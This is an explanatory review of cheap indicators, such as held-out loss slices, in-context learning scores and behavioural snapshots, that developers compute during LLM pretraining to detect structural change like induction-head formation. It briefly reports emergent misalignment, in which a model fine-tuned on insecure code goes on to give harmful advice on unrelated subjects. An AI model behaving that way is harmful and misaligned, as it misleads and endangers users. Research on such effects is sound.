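# Cheap indicators of structural change computed during large training runs

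## What changes inside a model during training, and what an indicator must detect

A large language model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Throughout such a run, developers watch the training loss, a single curve of average prediction error. They can also track indicators. An indicator is a number, or a small set of numbers, computed repeatedly during training to show how the model is developing, such as the error on one kind of text, the score on a short test, or a statistic of the model's internal signals.

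Indicators are of interest because a model can change how it computes its outputs with little visible effect on the loss. Such a change counts as structural when evidence other than the indicator establishes it. An indicator flags the change if its value moves distinctly at or before the time of the change.

### Steps, loss and the parts of a model

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each training step, the program takes a batch of text, computes the model's prediction at every position, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. For the models released with *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens.

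The next-token loss at one position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training curve plots the average loss over all positions in a batch. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that this average combines many things a model may learn at different times. Trott cites work on models of about 124 million parameters whose predictions came closest to word frequencies around step 1,000, then to the statistics of word pairs, then to those of longer and longer sequences. The loss curve alone does not show that order.

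A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. Anyone who loads it can run new text through the model as it was at that step. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ with every input even though the parameters stay fixed until the next training step.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of activations, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Pythia-1B, for example, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 components.

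A circuit is a set of components that interventions show to carry out a particular computation. Intervening means altering an internal signal and measuring the effect on the output. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used interventions to find 26 components of Pythia-1B that match closing brackets to opening ones. Removing the part of the activations that encodes which brackets are still open cut accuracy on held-out strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. An indicator has to be checked against this kind of evidence, which takes far more labour to produce than the indicator does.

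### The induction head as an example

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and documented the formation of induction heads, which has been the standard example of structural change since. Suppose token A is followed by token B in a text, and A appears again later. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position carries information about A. When A recurs, the induction head, which is in a later layer, uses that information to find B's position, attends to it, and raises the probability of B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data, which is why the researchers identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. The mechanism needs two layers, and one-layer models never formed it.

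The heads appeared abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning, meaning the fall in loss at later positions as the model has more preceding text to use, improved in the same window. Loss had largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a passage before this window, but afterwards it kept falling beyond that point. The in-context learning score (the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens) rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training.

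The average loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change, and most of the differences were in repeated text. The end of the name "Dursleys" became much easier to predict, since the name had occurred earlier. "Potter" after "Mrs" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed each previous "Mrs". These increases and decreases in loss partly cancel, and averaging over tokens that do not repeat anything shrinks the remaining difference.

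Even so, this change was easy to detect. The bump was the only part of the loss curve that was not convex, and the researchers took its visibility as a sign that the change was widespread. They expected the emergence of arithmetic to be microscopic on the same curve. A new circuit that lowered the loss by a full nat on one token in ten thousand would lower the average by only 0.0001 nats.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. When the architecture was modified so that a single layer could do what induction heads do, one-layer models showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier. For the largest models, the evidence is only that the heads and the improvement appear at about the same time, measured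 at just 15 points in training. Olsson and colleagues allow that some third development, such as a general capacity to combine layers, might cause both.

Grokking and emergent misalignment also serve as test cases for indicators. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples almost perfectly but still fails on held-out ones. Its held-out accuracy climbs, often steeply, only after much more training. Researchers usually produce grokking with toy problems such as modular addition, where they can work out the finished circuit and date its formation independently. Emergent misalignment arises in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad misaligned behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write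 insecure code may begin to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

### The open checkpoint suites

Most companies keep their intermediate checkpoints private, so research on indicators relies on a few open checkpoint suites, which are model families whose developers publish many checkpoints from training.

| Suite | Model sizes (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Typical gap between checkpoints |
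|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, 70M to 12B | 300B | 2.1B tokens, much less before step 1,000 |
| Amber | 7B | 1.26T | 3.5B tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T (7B), 5T (13B), up to 6T | 1,000 steps, with wider gaps early in the 1B run |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T (7B), 5.5T (32B) | about 4B tokens (7B) |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T | about 210B tokens (8B) |

Pythia is the oldest of the five and still the most convenient for studying early training. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints per model, at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. They trained each model size twice, once on the full dataset and once on a version without near-duplicates. For each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes are not due to the order of the documents.

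*LLM360* (2023) describes Amber, a single model whose developers shuffled the training data, cut it into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after each one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents the 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B* page gives the token counts for the smaller two. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints and the training logs. After pretraining, OLMo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens of selected material and then on long documents, so it is also known when the training data changed. *Apertus* (2025), by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, documents a Swiss project with text from 1,811 languages. Apertus has the longest training run of the five and the widest gaps between checkpoints.

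### What the gaps hide

Only one of Pythia's 154 checkpoints falls inside the induction window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens). Amber also has one, at 3.5 billion. In the 32B model of OLMo 3, step 1,000 is already past the window at 8.4 billion tokens, according to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). The first Apertus-8B checkpoint comes at 210 billion, about forty times the token count at which the window ends. Olsson and colleagues measured the window in their own models, and the timing may differ somewhat in these suites, but a change of that duration would still fall between most of these checkpoints.

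Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into this problem with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. In OLMo 3 7B, they could extract these vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, at the third checkpoint they sampled (about 13 billion tokens). When they repeated the work on Apertus, they had to start at 210 billion tokens, too late to check when the vectors first appeared. The method also needs a model that writes fairly coherent text, so the vectors may exist in OLMo before the method can find them.

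Researchers widen the gaps further by using only some of the checkpoints, since each one takes time to download and run. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) used 10 of Amber's 360. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 from the main stage of OLMo 3 7B, with none between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000. That gap covers about 2.1 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Pythia's entire training run. Sampling densely at the start is sensible, but some changes come late. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training.

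Measurements taken at growing intervals are usually plotted on a logarithmic time axis, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. For example, the quantity *y* = 1 − e^(−*t*/2000), where *t* is the training step, approaches its final value at a steadily slowing pace. On an ordinary axis, the curve is steepest at step 0 and flattens from there, with no apparent onset. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to Pythia's last step, 143,000, the same curve looks like a plateau, a sudden rise and another plateau. It reaches 10% of its final value at step 211, which is 45% of the way across the page. It then climbs to 90% by step 4,605, over roughly the next quarter of the page, and is almost flat after that.

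This happens because the slope on a logarithmic axis is d*y*/d(ln *t*) = *t* · d*y*/d*t*, the true rate of change multiplied by the elapsed time. In the example, this product peaks at step 2,000, although the true rate has been falling since the first step. Tables of differences between neighbouring checkpoints have the same distortion. If a quantity grows at a constant rate, its differences double from one Pythia checkpoint to the next up to step 512. Dividing each difference by the number of steps between the checkpoints removes the effect. A loss that levels off smoothly is convex throughout on a linear axis, so the non-convex stretch that Olsson and colleagues reported is better evidence of an event than any steep section of a logarithmic plot.

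The choice of score can also produce false jumps. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a dispute over whether new abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because measures such as accuracy show no improvement until performance passes a threshold. Switching to continuous measures removed the jumps in some studies but not in others.

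### Three tests for an indicator

The timing test is whether the indicator moves when the structural change happens, or earlier. The change has to be dated independently of the indicator, ideally by repeating interventions at successive checkpoints. Trott describes such a study on Pythia, which examined how models separate the senses of an ambiguous word such as "lamb". The ability began to improve rapidly around step 1,000, certain attention heads began attending to the disambiguating word at about the same time, and disabling those heads hurt performance only after that point. The neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000, so the timing of these events can be compared only to within about a billion tokens.

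An indicator passes the quiet test if it stays still when no structural change is happening. Events such as a scheduled change in the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) or a switch of data can move an indicator without any structural change. Olsson and colleagues checked that their window coincided with no scheduled change of this kind. Slow drift is harder to handle. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, found that the typical size of both parameters and activations in an OLMo 7B model shrank during pretraining. An alarm set at a fixed level on such a quantity will eventually go off even if the model's structure hasn't changed. Researchers can use interventions to prove that a circuit formed, but only for circuits they thought to look for, so a stretch of training that seems uneventful may contain a change nobody has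 found.

The added-value test checks whether the indicator gives any information beyond the loss curve and the step count. Most quantities in a training run drift in one direction, so any two of them will correlate. At all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues measured how sharply the model's predictions change when each component's parameters are shifted slightly at random, and compared this with the effect of removing the component. The median correlation between the two curves was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after they controlled for loss, step and the overall size of the weights.

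Changes from one checkpoint to the next did better, at 0.51 with the same controls. But replacing each component's own removal effect with the median over all components gave nearly the same figure, 0.50. This suggests that the measurement tracks a trend shared by the whole model and adds little about which component is changing. It might still be useful as a general warning of change, but it would be poor at locating it.

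### Online use and replay

Developers can compute an indicator online, meaning during the run, or in replay, meaning later, from saved checkpoints. Merrill's study used replay. After a run with stability problems, Merrill passed 500 documents through the saved checkpoints and found that a few activations had grown far larger than the rest, which may help explain the instability. Nearly all the evidence on indicators comes from replay, and an indicator that works in replay may not work online.

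One reason is that a replay can use information from later in the run. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each persona vector with the one from the end of pretraining, and the similarity rose steadily from about 0.3. That curve can't be computed during a run because the final vector doesn't exist yet. Their other measure, the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints, could be. Ji and colleagues scaled their parameter shifts by the size of the weights at the final checkpoint, so a live version would need a different scale. Less visibly, a researcher who already knows when induction heads form can choose the smoothing, the threshold and the stretch of training to plot with that timing in mind.

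Developers who compute an indicator during training can measure as often as their budget allows, rather than only at the checkpoints somebody chose to save. Going back for finer detail afterwards is only partly possible. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* release offers checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, but Ai2 made them in a second run, after the original had finished. Within that range the two releases share only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which leaves gaps of 21 billion tokens in the original. The second run began from the same parameters, but Ai2 warns that it is not identical to the first because large training runs are not fully deterministic. An abrupt change in the rerun may therefore have come at a slightly different step in the original.

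## Loss on held-out slices of data

Suppose a model acquires a skill that cuts the loss on 0.5% of tokens by 2 nats. The average loss over all tokens falls by 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats. If the average is 2.5 nats, that is a 0.4% drop, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary decline in loss during training. Developers can detect such a change by measuring loss separately on a held-out slice, a fixed subset of text or token positions kept out of training. On a slice that contains only the affected tokens, the loss falls by the full 2 nats.

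A change confined to a slice is easier to detect in the slice's average loss than in the whole set's, even though the slice's average is noisier because it covers fewer tokens. If the slice holds a fraction *f* of the tokens, the effect is larger by a factor of 1/*f*, while the random error of the mean is larger by only 1/√*f*, assuming that token losses are independent and equally variable inside and outside the slice. For *f* = 0.005, the effect is 200 times larger and the error about 14 times larger. Measuring the same tokens at every checkpoint also removes much of the random error from comparisons between checkpoints. Distinguishing a new skill from general improvement is harder.

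In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded the loss on individual held-out tokens at successive checkpoints. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, with a starting level, a final level, a steepness and a midpoint, and took the midpoint as the token's learning time. The typical drop was about 0.8 nats. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones. The sum of the fitted curves closely matched the smooth decline of the average loss.

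This match does not prove that each token's loss fell abruptly, because an S-shaped curve that isn't steep also fits a gradual decline. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) provide better evidence in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They followed one million unseen tokens through five runs and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, at surprisingly consistent times across runs.

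A learning time can be computed only in replay, because the fit requires the part of the loss curve after the drop. The current loss on a group of tokens can be computed online, but someone has to choose the group.

### Slices by source

The simplest choice is to group text by where it came from. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 546 domains from 16 sources, including 100 Reddit communities, 100 programming languages and academic papers sorted by field. Its target was at least 100,000 tokens per domain. With 100,000 tokens and an illustrative standard deviation of 3 nats for single-token losses, the random error in a domain's average loss is about 0.01 nats.

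Developers already use smaller sets of this kind. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that the validation set used in OLMo 3 training contains 18,523 documents from sources such as books, web pages, Reddit, code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers convert loss per token into bits per byte by dividing it by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 2.5 nats at 4.5 bytes per token is 0.80 bits per byte. The tokenizer stays the same within a single run, so loss per token is enough there.

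Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, varying only the training corpus. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. One model, trained only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of arXiv papers and 14 on another collection of academic text. The first figure corresponds to a loss of 12.9 nats, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens (10.8 nats). The arXiv collection contained a lot of LaTeX markup, so the gap reflects how the two collections were prepared more than what the model had learned about science.

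For the three models trained only on web pages, perplexity on some domains rose as training continued, which an average over all text would have concealed. For the three whose corpora included curated sources such as books and papers, the gaps between models stayed stable through most of training. One of these three then showed sharp spikes on several sources at its final checkpoint. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the checkpoint fell just after the training loss had recovered from a small spike. If so, the spikes in the domain curves reflected a disturbance that the training loss no longer showed, not a structural change.

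Learning rate schedules also cause false alarms. Loss improves when the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so Magnusson and colleagues recommend comparing intermediate checkpoints only at the same fraction of their runs. In a live run, a scheduled fall in the learning rate can change the loss on every domain at once. A change in only one domain is therefore more informative than a change in all of them, though it still doesn't show which skill changed.

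A skill confined to rare tokens can also be nearly as hard to see in a domain's average loss as in the overall average, because common tokens can dominate both. In a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters, 5% of the distinct strings in the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss on text from 100 web domains. Each of these strings had a low average loss, but they occurred very often.

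Wang and colleagues found that domains also differ in when they are typically learned. On average, tokens from books, papers and general web text were learned earliest, followed by mathematics and factual material, and then question answering, reasoning and code. A late fall in the loss on code is therefore normal, and a developer needs a record of earlier runs to recognise an abnormal one.

### Slices by token position

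Grouping tokens by position tests how well a model uses the text it has already read. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues does this with two positions:

score = (average loss at the 500th token) − (average loss at the 50th token),

with both averages taken over many passages. The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict. More than 75% of the final gap appeared as induction heads formed, and models with two or more layers ended with about the same score, whatever their size.

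The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusion. By the 50th token, a model has usually had enough text to identify the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token passages. The researchers also plotted how fast loss falls with the logarithm of position, which shows the change without singling out two positions.

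Subtracting one loss from the other cancels any change that affects both positions equally, such as an overall improvement in vocabulary, whereas a plain domain average would include it. However, the score is noisier because each passage contributes only one token at each position. With the same illustrative standard deviation of 3 nats, 10,000 passages would give a random error of about 0.04 nats, which is small enough to detect the change of at least 0.25 nats in the induction window but too large to detect a change of 0.01 nats.

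The score and induction heads changed in the same window, so the score passes the timing test for these heads, at least at the resolution of the available checkpoints. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later strengthened the evidence for a causal link in larger models. It reports that disabling induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an in-context prediction task and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. The task used synthetic token sequences, so the result does not show how much of the score on ordinary text depends on these heads.

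After the window the score is nearly flat at about 0.4, but the model could still be changing how it uses context. Loss at the 50th token continues to fall during training, so a constant gap means that loss at the 500th token is falling by the same amount. Olsson and colleagues point out that a fixed reduction in loss is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point and may require further mechanisms.

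The score can also lag behind a circuit's formation. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Its induction heads appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and the in-context learning score moved in the same period. But between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit had already begun to write to and read from the same part of the activations. The researchers say this preceded any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

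### Slices by the kind of prediction

Some tokens are predictable from the previous word alone, while others depend on a longer phrase or on text several paragraphs back. For each token, Wang and colleagues measured the shortest context that gave a model 90% of its full-context performance. Tokens that needed more context were learned later on average, and the trend continued past 256 tokens of context. If held-out data is sliced by how much context each prediction needs, loss should therefore fall on one slice after another, starting with the slice that needs the least.

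Hoogland and colleagues observed such a sequence in their small model. They compared its predictions with bigram frequencies, which record how often one token follows another in the corpus. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's cross-entropy with these frequencies was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. For phrases of three and four tokens, they divided the loss on the last token of ordinary text fragments by the loss on the last token of a fixed set of common phrases. This ratio increased greatly between steps 900 and 6,500, before the in-context learning score changed.

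An intervention supports the middle stage. Predicting phrases longer than two tokens requires word order, which this model got from a positional embedding, a set of numbers that marks each token's position. Setting these numbers to zero raised the test loss only after step 900 of training, when the phrase measure was improving. So in this model, the measure's improvement coincided with a change in what the network used internally. However, the model is tiny and has no MLPs.

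### Behavioural phases across 1,418 model instances

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether a sequence of this kind holds more widely. They examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each run separately. They trained 18 of the models for this study (the Parc models in the table), and for each seed they gave the three architectures the same text in the same order. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

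| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Seeds per size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | ten sizes, 14M to 12B | ten up to 410M, one above | the Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117M, 345M | four | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | transformer | 160M | six | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | state-space model | 130M | six | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | recurrent network | 169M | six | OpenWebText |

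The main test set consisted of 77,999 words, each in its own sentence. The researchers took the sentences from a web corpus, removed any that appeared in the models' training data, and chose a word in fifth position or later that was a single token for every model. At each checkpoint they computed the log-probability the model gave to each word. They then compared these values with three simple predictors.

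The first predictor was word frequency in the training corpus. The second was n-gram probability, the estimated probability of a word given the *n* − 1 words before it, for *n* up to 5. If a phrase occurred in the corpus, the estimate was its count divided by the count of the phrase without its last word. If it did not, the researchers dropped the earliest word, repeated the calculation and multiplied the result by 0.4. The third was semantic similarity, measured as the cosine similarity between a standard vector for the word and the average vector of the words before it.

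When each n-gram predictor was considered separately, the models' log-probabilities correlated most closely first with word frequency, then with two-word statistics, and so on up to five-word statistics. As the correlation with each longer n-gram rose, the correlations with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in larger models. The order was the same in all three architectures.

Because the predictors correlate with each other, the researchers also fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint, with word frequency, 5-gram probability and semantic similarity as joint predictors. The coefficients went through three phases:

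1. The weight on word frequency rose sharply from about zero to its peak, and the weight on semantic similarity rose with it. The weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero.
2. The weight on word frequency fell and the weight on 5-gram probability rose sharply. With one of the two sets of word vectors, the weight on similarity dipped briefly near the start of this phase.
3. All the weights changed more slowly and began to level off.

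When the frequency weight peaked, the three predictors together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell, most steeply in the largest models, but it was below 50% only in the first steps of training, up to step 32 for most models. Results on a separate set of 39,474 words were almost identical, so the regressions were not overfitting.

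These phases do not depend on the choice of time axis, since a logarithmic axis cannot turn a steady rise into a rise followed by a fall. After step 1,000, the sampled Pythia checkpoints are mostly at doublings (steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on), so the timing of a peak is known only to within a factor of about two.

The timing of the phases also varies between models. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger Open-GPT2 model entered them later than the smaller one. The models trained on OpenWebText processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia, yet generally reached each phase in fewer steps. A developer who expects a phase at a particular token count may therefore raise a false alarm about a healthy run.

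The regression could run during training because each value requires only the current model and n-gram counts that developers can prepare in advance. It is less clear whether it detects structural change. A model's predictions may correlate with 5-gram statistics because the model has stored common phrases or because both follow regularities in the language, and the regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the third phase, the weights level off just as the largest Pythia models begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues take this to mean that the models' predictions now reflect more complex cues. An indicator built from these three predictors would reveal almost nothing about what those cues are.

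### How much the curves vary between seeds

If the loss on a slice behaves oddly in a single run, a developer needs to know how much such curves differ by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) made this measurable by adding 45 models to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, each size has ten seeds, all with the original checkpoint schedule. Each seed changes both the initial parameters and the way documents are combined into batches.

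Michaelov and colleagues included these runs in their study, and the seeds differed so little that the error bands on most of their correlation curves are almost invisible. The clearest variation came in the first ten steps. In their own models, from step 80 onwards, the word log-probabilities of any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the architectures differed. Because this indicator normally varies so little, a visible departure deserves attention. One Open-GPT2 checkpoint, at step 256,000 of a single seed, showed such a departure.

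Individual answers vary more between seeds than average accuracy does. van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models trained with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000, although average accuracy was similar across seeds. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. The later agreement of about 0.5 is a reason to avoid very small slices, since a handful of examples may behave differently in the next run even if the wider skill develops on schedule.

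Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. To look for earlier signs, the researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its parameters, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. Long before their accuracy fell, the outlier runs entered one of these states too early and did not make the next transition seen in normal runs.

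The sequence of states has not worked as an early warning, because predicting final accuracy from it required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The method also standardises each statistic across seeds, so it needs other runs of the same size with different seeds. With all checkpoints included, the states explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy at 410 million parameters, but this regression used only ten runs, and two extreme ones dominated it.

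The stable runs at 410 million parameters also varied more than those at smaller sizes. Every seed at 160 million parameters made the first transition at about step 2,000, whereas at 410 million the average was step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even without the two outliers. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, so it cannot show whether variation grows further in the much larger models that developers usually train only once.

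### Finding slices by grouping loss trajectories

The slices described so far reveal only changes that someone anticipated, so an unforeseen skill stays hidden in the average loss. An alternative is to record the loss on many individual examples and look for groups whose losses change together.

Olsson and colleagues used a simple version of this approach. They measured the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, at every saved point in training. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of losses vary most. When they plotted training along the first two directions, the path of every model with more than one layer turned abruptly in the induction window. They detected a broad change this way without choosing a slice in advance, but they still had to read individual tokens to discover that it concerned repeated text.

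Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and measured the loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps. They then used a clustering algorithm to group tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes, setting aside those that fitted no group. The clusters largely separated the digit positions, such as the thousands and the units, but did not isolate carrying (adding a 1 from the column to the right). In the best cluster, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry.

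One reason is that a single token can depend on several skills. Predicting a digit may require both column addition and carrying, and its loss curve mixes the two. The researchers therefore developed POLCA, a method that divides each change in an example's loss among different directions in parameter space. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the main part of the change between two checkpoints is

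(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance the parameters moved along *b*),

to which they add a correction for curvature. They took the directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply, adding a new one every 200 steps for a total of 50. For each direction they added up the changes over time and clustered the resulting curves.

With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carry tokens. This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because clustering separately in many directions produces more clusters and so more chances of a pure one. But the second direction alone produced a cluster with 90% carries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

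Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted hidden breakthroughs, which they defined as clusters whose curves, on average, accelerated most after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Of the clusters POLCA found, 35.5% met this definition, while none of those found by clustering the plain loss did. This count is weaker evidence than the carrying result because every curve, even one of pure noise, has a point of greatest acceleration. The formula can therefore assign a breakthrough date to a cluster where nothing abrupt happened.

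They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two grammatical categories. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another case, the loss fell on a cluster of noun phrases that rename the noun before them while it rose on a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Grouping by plain loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training. The labels and timing make these clusters plausible candidates for structural change, but confirming them would take interventions on the model's components.

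In its present form, POLCA can only be run on saved checkpoints after training ends, because it discards directions along which the average loss is higher at the last checkpoint than at the first. It also needs frequent checkpoints and repeated estimates of the loss's curvature, and the researchers name both as obstacles to using it on large models.

Trajectory grouping does not require naming a skill in advance, but the held-out text must still contain enough examples of it. A skill that affects 0.5% of tokens has 25 examples in a set of 5,000 tokens, and a clustering algorithm may treat those as outliers. A set of one million tokens would contain 5,000 examples.

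Developers could avoid some of this work by finding groups in a small run and then logging each group's average loss during a large one. This is plausible because token learning is consistent between runs. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to choose training data. They measured learning times with a 290-million-parameter model, identified the samples with the most tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and gave those samples more weight when they continued training from step 2,000. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. Their experiment shows that token trajectories from one run can be useful in another, but it did not test whether the groups' losses would reveal a structural change in a larger model.

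## Small behavioural tests run at each checkpoint

Held-out slices measure how well a model predicts existing text. Developers can test which of two rules a model follows by writing prompts on which the rules give different answers and scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint. A short, fixed set of such prompts is a behavioural snapshot.

### Scoring without generating text

Early in pretraining, a model may respond to a question with more questions, or give the answer in a form that a grading script cannot parse. Researchers therefore score candidate answers instead of having the model write its own. They append each candidate to the prompt, run the model on the combined text, and add up the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets the highest total.

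The same calculation yields a margin, P(correct) − P(wrong), which developers should log beside accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and the wrong one 0.51 on every prompt, so its accuracy is 0%. If training then shifts 0.02 of probability from the wrong answer to the right one, accuracy jumps to 100%, while the average margin rises only from −0.02 to +0.02. The margin can also show a change that accuracy misses, such as a rise from −0.8 to −0.1 while accuracy stays at zero.

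Even the margin can make steady progress look abrupt. If the two answers' probabilities sum to 1, the difference between their log-probabilities must change by 5.9 nats to raise the right answer from 5% to 95%. When that difference grows at a constant rate, the right answer's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Logging the difference in nats alongside the margin requires no extra evaluation.

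Some sudden improvements appear even when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers used accuracy, the probability of the right answer or a squared-error score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained with different random seeds to add numbers. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

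Probability scores are also less noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divided the spread of scores among comparable models by the variation among the last few checkpoints of a run. Replacing the usual pass-or-fail score with bits per byte on the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Ettinger and colleagues used the same measure while developing OLMo 3 to evaluate small models whose accuracy was still at chance. Its disadvantage as an indicator is that a model that gets better at mathematical notation in general assigns higher probability to both correct and wrong answers. Subtracting the score of a wrong answer in the same format removes most of that effect.

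The number of prompts also affects how noisy a score is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training models by reinforcement learning, gives a 95% error band of about ±16 points for an accuracy near 50% measured on 36 questions. With 1,000 questions, the band is about ±3 points. The best scores on the 36-question set shrank by 7 to 11 points when the developers used 500 samples. As with held-out slices, reusing the same questions cancels some of this error, but answers can still flip back and forth on questions where the model is nearly undecided. More questions don't always help. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole exam.

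### Grammatical minimal pairs

The simplest test checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in only one respect. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim".

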